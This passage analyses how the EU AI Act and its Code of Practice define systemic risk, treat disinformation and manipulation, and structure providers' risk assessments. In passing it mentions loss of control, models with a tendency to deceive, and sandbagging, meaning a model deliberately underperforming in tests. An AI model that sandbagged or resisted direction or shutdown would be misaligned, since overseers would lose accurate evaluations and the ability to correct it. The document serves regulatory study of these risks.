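A recital creates no duty by itself, so a risk that fails the conditions in Article 3(65) does not become systemic because a recital mentions it. For example, the recital mentions discrimination, but a provider does not have to treat it as a systemic risk if it can show that its new model discriminates no more than ordinary models do and causes no more harm by discriminating.

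The recital helps to choose between readings of the article. If "specific" excluded every category of risk that older models share, most of the recital's list would be pointless, which the legislators can hardly have intended. As Hacker and colleagues note, the recital also describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities, which supports comparing degrees of risk. A provider would therefore be in a weak position if it ignored a listed risk without examining it, though it may examine the risk and conclude that it does not meet the definition.

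### How the Code turns the definition into a test

Appendix 1 of the Code of Practice, in the copy Zacherl maintains, gives signatories a procedure for applying the definition. Gardhouse and colleagues describe two tracks in it, an open search for risks and an assessment of four specified risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must carry out.

In the open search, the signatory first lists risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. It compiles the list from five types of risk, which match the five kinds of negative effect in Article 3(65), from public health to society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, the concentration of power, and risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and the welfare of non-human beings. It must also consider past incidents and information from the AI Office.

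The signatory then examines the nature of each risk. Three "essential characteristics" repeat the definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and this impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Six "contributing characteristics" also inform the decision: whether the risk grows with capabilities, whether it grows with reach, how fast it can materialise, whether it can set off other risks, how hard it is to reverse, and whether a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm. The Code does not specify how many of the six must be present or how much weight each has.

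The signatory also looks for the sources of the risk, which the Code divides into three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as operating autonomously or deceiving people. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as inventing facts or discriminating. The third group covers "affordances", meaning what the model's configuration and access make possible, and the circumstances of its release. Examples are access to tools, the number of users and how easily someone can remove the safeguards.

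Whatever the search finds, the signatory must also assess four specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
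- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

### An example: help with a pathogen

Suppose a new model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus and identify mistakes from photographs of failed attempts, while earlier models could only repeat what textbooks say. The risk belongs to two of the five types, public health and public security.

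The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities because the new model helps an attacker much more than older models did. If older models had helped as much, the risk would fail this part of the test, however dangerous the virus. An epidemic would clearly affect the Union market by closing workplaces and disrupting trade. That impact would come from a foreseeable effect on public health.

The virus example meets the value chain condition less clearly, because the virus would spread through infection and not through companies that build on the model. But every product with access to the model could offer the same help unless someone blocked it, so the risk spreads along the value chain even if the harm does not. That probably satisfies the Act. The Code's wording fits this case less well because it applies the condition to the impact.

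| Contributing characteristic | The pathogen case |
|---|---|
| Grows with capabilities | Yes: better guidance lets less skilled people succeed |
| Grows with reach | Partly: more users include more possible attackers, but one is enough |
| Materialises quickly | An outbreak could grow before anyone traces it to the model |
| Triggers other risks | An epidemic can overload hospitals and interrupt supplies |
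| Is hard to reverse | Deaths are permanent, and the virus may keep circulating |
| Has an asymmetric impact | A handful of people could harm millions |

The most important source of the risk is the model's biological capability. Other sources are its ability to process images and any weakness in its safeguards that lets a user get around them.

The risk clearly counts as systemic, but a signatory would have to assess it even if it did not, because it is one of the four specified risks. A signatory whose model is poor at biology must still analyse the risk before concluding that the danger is small. For a risk outside the four, a signatory can stop earlier if it decides that the risk is not systemic.

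### The meaning of the term in finance

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that a whole system breaks down. When a bank fails, the banks that lent it money lose that money and may fail too. A 2010 EU regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system with potentially serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy.

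Article 3(65) does not require such a chain of failures. In the pathogen example, one model does what a user asks, no other model fails, and the risk is still systemic. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) describes this as the difference between risks that arise inside a system and risks that also arise from a model's interaction with the society around it. He adds that financial crises are well documented, whereas many risks from general-purpose models are still speculative. In his view, the Act uses "systemic risk" mainly as a label for uncertainty about what these models might do.

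A judgment on the Digital Services Act suggests that EU courts will not adopt the financial meaning of "systemic risk". According to Palumbo's *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, the court in *Amazon v Commission* (2025) read that law's systemic risks as large-scale risks to society. EU Law Analysis (2026) notes that the court held, in paragraph 70, that online marketplaces can create such risks even though they are independent of one another. The judgment does not interpret the AI Act, which has its own definition, but that definition's references to reach and to society as a whole support a similar reading.

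The financial concept still points to a danger that assessing each model separately can miss. If several companies train their models on similar data, the models may all fail in the same way at the same time. Each provider could find its own model acceptable and overlook the combined effect. The Code partly covers this problem by listing interactions and collusion with other AI models as sources of risk.

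### Safety risks and fundamental rights

The drafters of the Code disagreed with some of its readers over how much weight to give extreme dangers, such as weapons and loss of control, relative to harms such as discrimination. An earlier draft required providers to consider "selected" systemic risks and left other types for "potential consideration". Carey criticises that draft for putting risks to fundamental rights in the optional group.

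The final Code dropped this division. ALLAI, which took part in the drafting, welcomes the change in its *GPAI Code of Practice* and considers fundamental rights properly integrated into the search for risks. Fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk, but the four specified risks barely mention them except under harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will pay much attention to discrimination or hallucinations when neither is on the mandatory list.

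The case for the short list depends on the word "specific". In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter argue that the Act's definition centers on risks specific to frontier capabilities. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and asked the Commission to limit enforcement to frontier-specific risks. Discrimination by hiring software depends heavily on how an employer uses it, which the model's developer cannot see, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems already cover such software. A long mandatory list could take staff and testing time away from dangers that only the developer can examine.

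The best argument on the other side also comes from Article 3(65), which lists fundamental rights alongside public health and safety without ranking them, and a voluntary code cannot change that. Hacker and colleagues point out that many uses of chatbots fall outside the high-risk rules, so those rules do not fill the gap completely. Carey expects developers to favour risks they can measure technically, which would leave out many effects on rights. ALLAI sees industry influence in the result, because the Code's reporting documents largely formalise what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing.

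Whether discrimination meets the definition is uncertain. Hacker and colleagues think it does, but they describe the evidence on model size as mixed, because some explicit biases shrink in larger models while implicit bias appears to grow in at least two model families. They therefore rely partly on the wider use of advanced models and people's greater trust in them. This part of their argument is weak because the definition requires the risk to be specific to capabilities, and wide use is a matter of reach. They make a similar argument about the environment, based on the energy that advanced models consume, but this consumption results from running a model and is not one of its capabilities.

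Most of the narrowing therefore comes from the Act, and the Code reinforces it through its choice of mandatory risks. Hacker and colleagues accept this and direct their proposals mainly at the legislators. They would remove the market condition and the link to the most advanced models from the definition, and use separate criteria, such as compute or company size, to decide which providers have duties under Article 55. In the meantime, they want guidelines or a new recital to confirm that an impact on the Union market includes effects on fundamental rights.

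## Where disinformation enters the assessment

Under the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model has to consider disinformation because Article 55 requires an assessment of systemic risks and recital 110 suggests that disinformation can be one of them. No article is devoted to disinformation itself. The Code of Practice is more specific. Its signatories must assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", consider false content when they search for further risks, and treat a model's tendency to produce misinformation as a possible source of risk. These provisions overlap, but they differ greatly in how much discretion they leave providers.

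### The wording of recital 110

The recital's first sentence lists "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" and negative effects on "democratic processes" among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose models. A later sentence, on risks that international approaches have identified, adds "the facilitation of disinformation" and harm to privacy, "with threats to democratic values and human rights".

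"Facilitation" covers a model that translates a campaign's posts, invents biographies for its fake accounts or writes the software that runs them, even if a person wrote every false sentence. The dissemination of false content requires no intent to deceive, so it also covers a chatbot that mistakenly gives many people the wrong election date. Negative effects on democratic processes do not require a falsehood, so they can include those of influence operations that use only accurate news stories.

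The reference to democratic values narrows the recital's phrase on disinformation. Suppose someone uses a model to spread rumours about a company and profits when its share price falls. This is disinformation under the Commission's definition, which includes deception for economic gain, but it hardly threatens democratic values. The provider would instead have to consider it as false content or as a risk to economic security, which the recital also lists.

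The recital lists misuse, model reliability and "novel or combined modalities" among the conditions that influence systemic risks. Using a model to produce propaganda is an example of misuse, a chatbot that gets facts wrong is unreliable, and a faked video with a matching voice combines modalities. The legislators therefore seem to have considered both deliberate and accidental falsehoods. The Code provides the practical detail.

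### A compulsory risk and a list of examples

The lists of risks in Zacherl's copy of the Code do not contain the word "disinformation". A signatory that has a model with systemic risk must assess harmful manipulation, regardless of how serious it considers that risk. It must also compile its own list of possible risks, and false content, democratic processes, and freedom of expression and information appear only among the examples it must "draw upon" for that list.

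The signatory can drop an example if it decides that the risk is not systemic for its model. Otherwise, its next step is to write scenarios, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes as a way to anticipate how a risk could arise in the real world.

Two signatories could treat the same danger very differently under this procedure. One might write a scenario about a chatbot that misinforms voters and test its model on questions about postal voting. The other might end its analysis early on the grounds that all chatbots make mistakes. The AI Office would have to judge whether that reason was good enough.

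Freedom of information is a less obvious example than the other two because both a model and its provider's precautions can undermine it. People find it harder to inform themselves when a model spreads falsehoods, but also when the provider blocks every question about politics. A careful assessment would therefore include the provider's filters.

The Code lists a model's tendency "to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information" as a source of systemic risk. This does not make misinformation a systemic risk in itself. If a model often invents polling hours, the signatory still has to ask what harm could follow and whether the risk meets the Act's conditions. Other sources on the list affect the answer, such as the model's ability to persuade or deceive, the number of end-users, and the vulnerability of the social environment. A country is presumably more vulnerable a week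 before a close election than a year later.

### The definition of harmful manipulation

The Code describes harmful manipulation as risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must be aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers and work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Each part of this description raises questions that the Code does not answer.

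The Code's glossary does not define "strategic". In ordinary use the word implies a plan, which excludes accidents. The plan can belong to any user of the model, not only the provider, because "enabling" covers anyone who uses it. The plan could arguably also be the model's own, since the list of sources includes a tendency to manipulate or deceive.

"Distortion" must mean more than a change in beliefs, or any election leaflet that persuaded someone would count, but the Code does not say where legitimate persuasion ends. False statements and a hidden speaker are the obvious signs of distortion, but accurate statements can distort beliefs too. If several hundred fake accounts posing as citizens post true stories about crime, readers may form a false idea of how many people are worried about it. Harmful manipulation can therefore include influence operations that contain no disinformation,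 though it excludes falsehoods that nobody planned. Distorted beliefs are enough, and the provider does not have to show that anyone would vote differently.

There is no numerical threshold for a "large" population. The voters of a member state clearly qualify and those of a village probably do not, but many cases in between are unclear. The alternative, high-stakes decision-makers, covers operations against a handful of people. A forged intelligence briefing for a minister would count, although the public never sees it and most people would sooner call it fraud or espionage than disinformation.

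Because the means are joined by "or", persuasion can be enough without any lie. The glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", which does not require intent. A chatbot that consistently gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote would meet this definition, but it would not count as harmful manipulation because there is no strategy. Some influence operations use none of the three means. Their organisers flood a forum with noise until people leave, or harass journalists into silence. The definition of harmful manipulation does not clearly cover these tactics, though a signatory could consider them as risks to democratic processes.

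The Code also includes "significantly enhancing capabilities" for the three means, particularly in multi-turn conversations and where people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it. The influence does not have to be hidden or conversational, because the glossary treats "including" as introducing a minimum, non-exhaustive set, and "particularly" only adds emphasis. A chatbot that openly identifies itself can still be a means of harmful manipulation, as can a flood of static articles.

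### How the wording changed between drafts

The chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts before the final text. The phrases that matter for disinformation changed in every one.

| Version | Name of the risk | Key phrase | Elections and false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Persuasion and manipulation | "large-scale disinformation or misinformation" | Election interference and loss of trust in the media are compulsory examples |
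| December 2024 | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | "harmful distortions of public discourse, knowledge and behaviour" | Election interference remains as an example |
| March 2025 | Harmful manipulation | "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons" | Democratic processes and false content move to an optional list |
| July 2025 | Harmful manipulation | "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | The definition mentions democratic processes, and signatories must draw on false content as an example |

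The first draft stayed close to recital 110 and repeated its reference to "democratic values and human rights". It would have required signatories to treat disinformation and misinformation as systemic risks without first asking whether they met the definition. The draft also added a harm that is not in the recital, the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which can occur without false statements or any intent to deceive.

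A month later, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) dropped both words. It limited the risk to manipulation "specific to high-impact capabilities of models such as autonomy, persuasion, and manipulation". One consideration in the drafters' choice of risks was whether a model's provider can meaningfully assess them, though they accepted that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to mitigate it. Disinformation can easily be such a case, because a company can measure how well its model writes propaganda but cannot see what happens to the text on a social network.

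In the same document, the AI Office noted that the concept of systemic risk must be applied uniformly to all providers, including those that do not sign the Code. It suggested that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines. That would have done more to settle what counts as a systemic risk, because the definition in Article 3(65) applies to providers whether or not they sign the Code.

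The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made the largest change. Its definition of harmful manipulation closely followed the Act's ban on manipulative AI systems. The definition required that someone take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. This is a poor test for disinformation, which often shifts many people's beliefs slightly without leading to an identifiable decision. The ban has the same weakness. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), the ban's requirements of significant harm and a direct causal link are very strict for uses of AI in elections.

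However, the third draft, from March, placed a heavy burden of proof on providers. As a guide, it treated the risk as present unless the provider could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that a system built on its model could use manipulative or deceptive techniques. The final text dropped this guide along with the tests of decision and harm, so it is not simply a stricter version of the third draft.

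The drafters explained that they had "sharpened" the compulsory list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called the removed risks serious but thought other parts of the Act, or laws such as the Digital Services Act, would address them better. A provider would have had to assess the effects of false content only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to its model's high-impact capabilities.

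Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected within days. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that they wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, because assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". They warned of models that facilitate foreign interference or election manipulation, and asked for assessment of these risks to be compulsory again. Civil society groups also wrote to her. Their letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), concentrated on fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

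Companies pushed in the other direction, mostly in general terms. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised provisions as "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements". The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. It is unclear whether any company asked for specific changes to the wording on manipulation.

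The final text met some of the critics' demands. It added the word "beliefs" to the definition, restored democratic processes to it, and listed the tendency to produce misinformation among the sources of risk, where the third draft had mentioned only a tendency to "hallucinate". Brando Benifei, who had signed the March letter, and Michael McNamara, his co-chair on the Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the result as a "compromise" but worried about how it would be implemented, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

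The European Partnership for Democracy was less satisfied. It asked for a separate risk category named "civic discourse and electoral processes", a phrase from the Digital Services Act, and for harmful manipulation to mention AI-enabled disinformation, targeted political advertising and deepfakes explicitly. The group was mistaken in its complaint that the Code refers to democracy-related risks only under harmful manipulation, because the Code also lists democratic processes among the examples for the open search. But the proposed category would change what signatories have to assess. The group wants it to cover false information about voting procedures, among other dangers. Under the present Code a signatory can decide that such errors are not systemic, whereas a compulsory category would require it to assess them even if nobody had planned them.

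### Five cases

Each case in the table concerns a national election in a member state. The table shows the route by which each case would enter the assessment of a signatory whose systemic-risk model is involved.

| Case | Route | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign agency has a model write 100,000 posts with false claims about a candidate | Harmful manipulation, with false content and democratic processes as further routes | Older and free models can write such posts too |
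| A campaign's chatbot talks to voters one by one and adapts its arguments to each | Harmful manipulation, through persuasion and personalised targeting | Accurate arguments from an openly identified chatbot may not be "distortion" |
| Voters get calls in which a candidate's cloned voice tells them to stay at home | Harmful manipulation, through deception | A specialised speech tool may have produced the voice, and Article 55 does not apply to its developer |
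| A chatbot gives wrong answers about how to vote | Open search: false content, democratic processes and freedom of information | Nobody planned the errors, and weaker models may make more of them |
| A chatbot repeats propaganda that someone planted on the web for it to find | Harmful manipulation, if the model "enables" the planner, and otherwise the open search | The planner never uses the model, and the fault may lie in the product's search function |

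The posts fit every element of the definition, so the only serious objection to including them is legal. The chatbot that persuades voters is closest to what the drafters had in mind, given their emphasis on conversations of several turns. The model's provider cannot know in advance whether a particular campaign's use amounts to distortion, because that depends on facts such as who pays for the chatbot and whether voters are told. But the Code covers risks from "enabling" distortion, so the provider should assess what a dishonest campaign could do with the model, even though an honest one might use it in the same way.

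If a general-purpose model generated the cloned voice, its provider has to assess that ability. If the model only wrote the script and selected the districts to call, it contributed to the operation, but any text model could have written two sentences telling people to stay at home. The definition would also cover a single call if the cloned voice told the head of the electoral commission to stop a vote count.

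The word "strategic" excludes wrong answers about voting that a chatbot gives by mistake. Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot how to vote and one answer in a hundred contains a wrong deadline. That misinforms 100,000 people, which might count as a success for a hostile campaign. Because there is no campaign, the risk would be considered only in the open search, where the provider may conclude that it is not systemic.

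The planted propaganda is harder to classify because the propagandist has a strategy but does not use the model. The propagandist publishes the same false story on hundreds of websites, and the chatbot repeats it to people who ask about the news. "Enabling" is broad enough to cover this, since the story might reach hardly anyone without the chatbot. The case also fits the Code's concern about influence that people cannot detect. A user sees a neutral summary and has no reason to suspect a propagandist, especially if the answer does not show where the claim came from.

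If a chatbot repeats a false story from its training data, the fault lies in the model. But if it found the story through a web search and summarised it correctly, one could object that the model may have worked as intended and that the fault lies in the search function, which belongs to the product. The Code weakens this objection by treating access to tools as a source of systemic risk. Telling a reliable website from a fabricated one is also partly a capability of the model, and a provider that sells its model for use with web search can foresee that the model will find false stories there.

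### Whether the risk is specific to advanced models

The objection to the 100,000 posts applies to much disinformation. Anyone who wants false posts can use an older model, run a free one on a rented computer, or hire writers. The risk may then be serious but still not meet Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.

Signatories must assess harmful manipulation despite the objection, because the Code already classifies it as a systemic risk. They could still use the objection in the open search to exclude false content and democratic processes. A provider outside the Code, such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, can use the objection to exclude disinformation as a whole.

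The reading of "specific" that fits the Act best requires the risk to be significantly greater for the most advanced models than for the rest. Because Article 3(65) refers to general-purpose models in the plural, a provider arguing that disinformation is not a specific risk must show that models well below the most advanced level are just as good at propaganda. Showing that a rival's equally advanced model is just as good is not enough.

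Simply saying that advanced models increase the scale of disinformation is a weak reply to the objection. If an older model can write 100,000 acceptable posts in a day, a newer one that can do the same adds nothing, and the older one is probably cheaper to run. The wording of the Code does not support this reply either. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code expressly includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", and for cyberattacks it also mentions "attack scaling", but its definition of harmful manipulation has neither phrase. A provider could argue that the drafters deliberately left out models that only make manipulation cheaper, although the list in the definition is not exhaustive.

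The argument from scale is stronger when it refers to running a disinformation operation rather than writing its texts. The propagandist also has to create accounts, give each a consistent character, answer replies, notice which stories spread and change the plan when a platform removes half the accounts. This used to require a staff. To do it for weeks with little supervision, a model needs long-term planning, tool use and autonomy, all of which the Code lists as capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk. An older model that loses track after an hour does not pose the same risk, even if its individual posts are equally good. The second draft's reference to "autonomy" supports this reading.

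A counterargument based on reach is that a flaw in a widely used model affects far more people than the same flaw in an obscure one. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, makes this argument for fundamental rights in general. CDT objects that, once a model qualifies as a systemic-risk model, the drafters also require each risk to be traced to the capabilities that make the model exceptional. CDT would look at the scale of the impact instead, since the most advanced models are likely to become the basis of many products and so amplify existing risks. It points out that recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with both capabilities and reach.

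The argument from reach is reasonable as policy, and it is the strongest one available in the case of wrong answers about voting. But it is incomplete as a reading of the Act, because the second hurdle is in Article 3(65) itself and wide reach does not remove it. The negotiators' letter of March 2025 has a similar problem. In it, they accused the drafters of confusing the conditions for classifying a model with the risks its provider must assess, but they cited the definition without its opening words about high-impact capabilities. The argument from reach also applies poorly to a propagandist, who is one user however many people read the posts.

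CDT also makes an argument that does not depend on reach. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, including infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If systemic risk is read narrowly, a provider might have to report a kind of harm that it never had to look for. This result is awkward but possible, because the Act could sensibly require providers to report harms that nobody had expected to be systemic.

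Personalisation is the best answer to the objection. Inserting a voter's name and town into a prepared text does not require an advanced model, but capability matters much more for holding a conversation, working out what the person cares about, answering each counter-argument and remembering it all the following week. If newer models do this significantly better, the added risk comes from their capabilities and the condition is met. Experiments are needed to establish whether newer models change more minds, and a provider cannot assume the result either way. The definition of harmful manipulation fits this argument well because it includes personalised targeting and puts particular emphasis on multi-turn conversations.

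A provider should therefore assess disinformation task by task, rather than ask whether the whole subject is specific to advanced models. It can compare its model with weaker ones on tasks such as writing posts, managing a network of accounts for a month, persuading people in conversation and recognising planted websites. If the models write posts equally well, the provider can give a sound reason for not treating that task as a systemic risk in the open search, but not for tasks on which its model does much better.

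The comparison has to be repeated as weaker models catch up. Once anyone can download a model that can run a network of false accounts, the legal case for assessing that ability in the open search weakens, even though more people can then misuse it.

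## The risk assessment a provider must carry out

Two duties in Article 55(1) together amount to a risk assessment. Point (a), as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires the provider to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and document its adversarial testing. Point (b) requires it to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level. *Recital 114*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for the evaluations to be done above all before a model first goes on the market, and for the risk assessment to continue afterwards.

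The Act leaves the method to the provider. The Code of Practice offers one, a cycle in which the signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the full cycle at least once before placing the model on the market.

### The Framework

The signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company will assess and limit the systemic risks of all its models. The *Safety & Security Chapter* (AI Act Documents) requires the Framework to contain the criteria for accepting a risk, the safeguards the company will need at each level of capability, and the names or roles of those responsible. The signatory must also describe whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, has a say in releasing a model.

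The Framework also has to include forecasts. For each risk it measures in tiers, the signatory estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory has to explain its assumptions. If a company expects to cross a tier within nine months but needs a year to build the safeguards for it, the forecast reveals the problem while there is still time to act.

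During a model's training, the signatory runs quick, often automated evaluations at "trigger points" it has chosen beforehand, such as each time the training compute doubles. These evaluations do not have to meet the standards for a full assessment, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

The signatory reviews the Framework at least once a year after a model's release. It must examine whether the procedures still suit its models and will suit those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also record every case where it did not follow the Framework, and why. A serious incident or a safeguard that has stopped working can make an earlier review necessary.

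### From a list of risks to an estimate

In the identification step, the signatory lists the four specified systemic risks and any others it finds in its open search. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the model could cause it. The Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, but they influence much of the later work. For instance, if a scenario involves a small criminal group, the signatory's testers have to get at least as much out of the model as such a group could.

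The signatory then gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as research literature, records of past incidents, interviews with experts and surveys of people the risk could affect. It can also examine what competing models can do, and search its own training data for signs of tampering. This material helps the signatory decide what to test.

The evaluations examine what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has. The Code mentions benchmarks and adversarial testing, as well as "human uplift studies", which typically compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait to study it. The signatory must also include open-ended testing, because a fixed set of questions can only reveal problems that its writers anticipated.

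A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's full abilities. The Code therefore requires this technical work, called "elicitation", to be state of the art. Testers may give the model better tools, more time to reason or additional training. They must also reduce the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since they could otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, though this is short for a study with human participants.

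The tests must be valid both inside and outside the laboratory, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. Validity outside the laboratory is harder to achieve. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only after another firm has combined the model with particular tools and deployed it as an agent. The Code partly addresses this by having signatories test the model with the kinds of tools they expect it to have once deployed.

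Risk modelling connects the test results to possible harm. The signatory traces the steps in each scenario and considers where the model would make a difference. If an attack has five steps and the model greatly helps with one, the overall danger depends on how hard the other four are. The signatory then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, which it may express in figures, such as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, considers this a major advance, because companies had mostly compared test scores with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. However, a one-word estimate can be too vague for anyone to check later.

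After release, the signatory monitors the model for evidence that a risk has become unacceptable. It can collect user feedback, reward people who report flaws, analyse records of use in ways that protect privacy, or watch social media for patterns of misuse. The signatories and the AI Office discussed this monitoring at a meeting on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office explained how data on actual use can complement tests done before release.

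### Outside evaluators

In addition to running their own tests, signatories must have qualified evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must be independent of the company in both finances and management. The requirement does not apply if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

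If the search fails, the signatory can still release the model, but it must take the additional uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable because very few people can test for some of these risks, but it means that outside testing may be missing where expertise is scarcest.

After release, the signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. It may not take legal action against them for their tests or for publishing the results, provided they follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

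### Risk tiers and the safety margin

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the signatory compares its findings with the "systemic risk tiers" it has defined in the Framework. The tiers must be measurable and must describe what a model can do, though they may also reflect its tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Without this rule, a company could define only tiers that its newest model has already passed, which would give no warning about the next one.

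Signatories must use tiers for the four specified risks, which include harmful manipulation. For any other systemic risk, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a company that has identified a risk to public mental health might find no measurable capability that tracks it and rely instead on the judgement of a panel of clinicians.

The signatory must also leave a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not set a numerical value for this margin.

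Suppose a company tests its model on 100 tasks and has set a tier at 60 successes. The model completes 48. If the company adds a margin of 15 because better tools have raised the scores of earlier models by that much, the result is 63 and it must treat the tier as reached. With a margin of 10, the result is 58 and the tier is not reached. The company chooses the margin, and that choice can decide whether the tier is reached. The Code mentions the accuracy of past assessments as something to consider, which suggests that a company that has underestimated its models before should use a larger margin.

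The signatory has to judge the model's overall systemic risk as well as each separate risk. How to combine a small risk of a cyberattack with a moderate risk to fundamental rights is left to the Framework.

### Proceeding, restricting or withdrawing

A signatory can still release a model that reaches a tier, but only with the safeguards its Framework requires for that tier, and only if the risk is acceptable with those safeguards in place. If a risk is unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the signatory must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It then adds safeguards, identifies and analyses the risks again, and decides again whether they are acceptable.

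The rule also covers a model's development and its use inside the company, so a provider may have to pause training if the result is unacceptable. But Papadatos notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. A company that uses a powerful model solely for its own research would not have to follow the procedure.

Some Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead if competitors are already releasing potentially unsafe systems. The measure on proceeding contains no such exception. According to CADE, the AI Office told signatories at the July 2026 meeting to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Office therefore tolerates them to some extent, even though a competitor's release of an unsafe model does not make the company's own model safer.

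The Code gives examples of safeguards but does not require any particular one. A company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or initially give access only to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and the company must test this more thoroughly the more its decision depends on them. It must also protect the model against theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

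### The Model Report

The provider records the results in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. In the report's central part, the provider justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a provider might write that its justification depends on nobody having found a way around its filter for a certain kind of request. If someone finds one, the provider has to revise the report.

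The report also includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, the reports of outside evaluators, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory adds at least five randomly chosen samples of test inputs and the model's outputs. Five samples are too few to verify a score, but they can expose a badly designed test. The AI Office can ask for more. The signatory also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

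| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First Framework | Approved within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Access to the Framework and its updates | Five business days after approval |
| Model Report | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the signatory provides an interim report |
| Regular update of the Model Report | At least every six months for the signatory's most capable models |
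| Access to an updated Model Report | Five business days after approval |

The 15-day delay is available only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The interim report must already contain the justification for going ahead. Small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail.

The six-monthly update is unnecessary if the model has not changed since the last report, or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. Some events require an update at any time, such as a serious incident or a new testing method that casts doubt on earlier results. If the provider changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, it must complete a new assessment before customers get the changed version.

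Signatories must also keep detailed records of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They do not have to send these to the AI Office unless it asks.

### Who is responsible inside the company

A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong interest in finding the risks acceptable. Commitment 8 addresses this by requiring signatories to divide up four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is adequate.

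The Code describes a division of responsibilities that counts as sufficient if it suits the risks. A committee of the supervisory board has oversight, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks those activities create. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and may not run research or products. Internal auditors check the whole arrangement. Everyone with these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company may not retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

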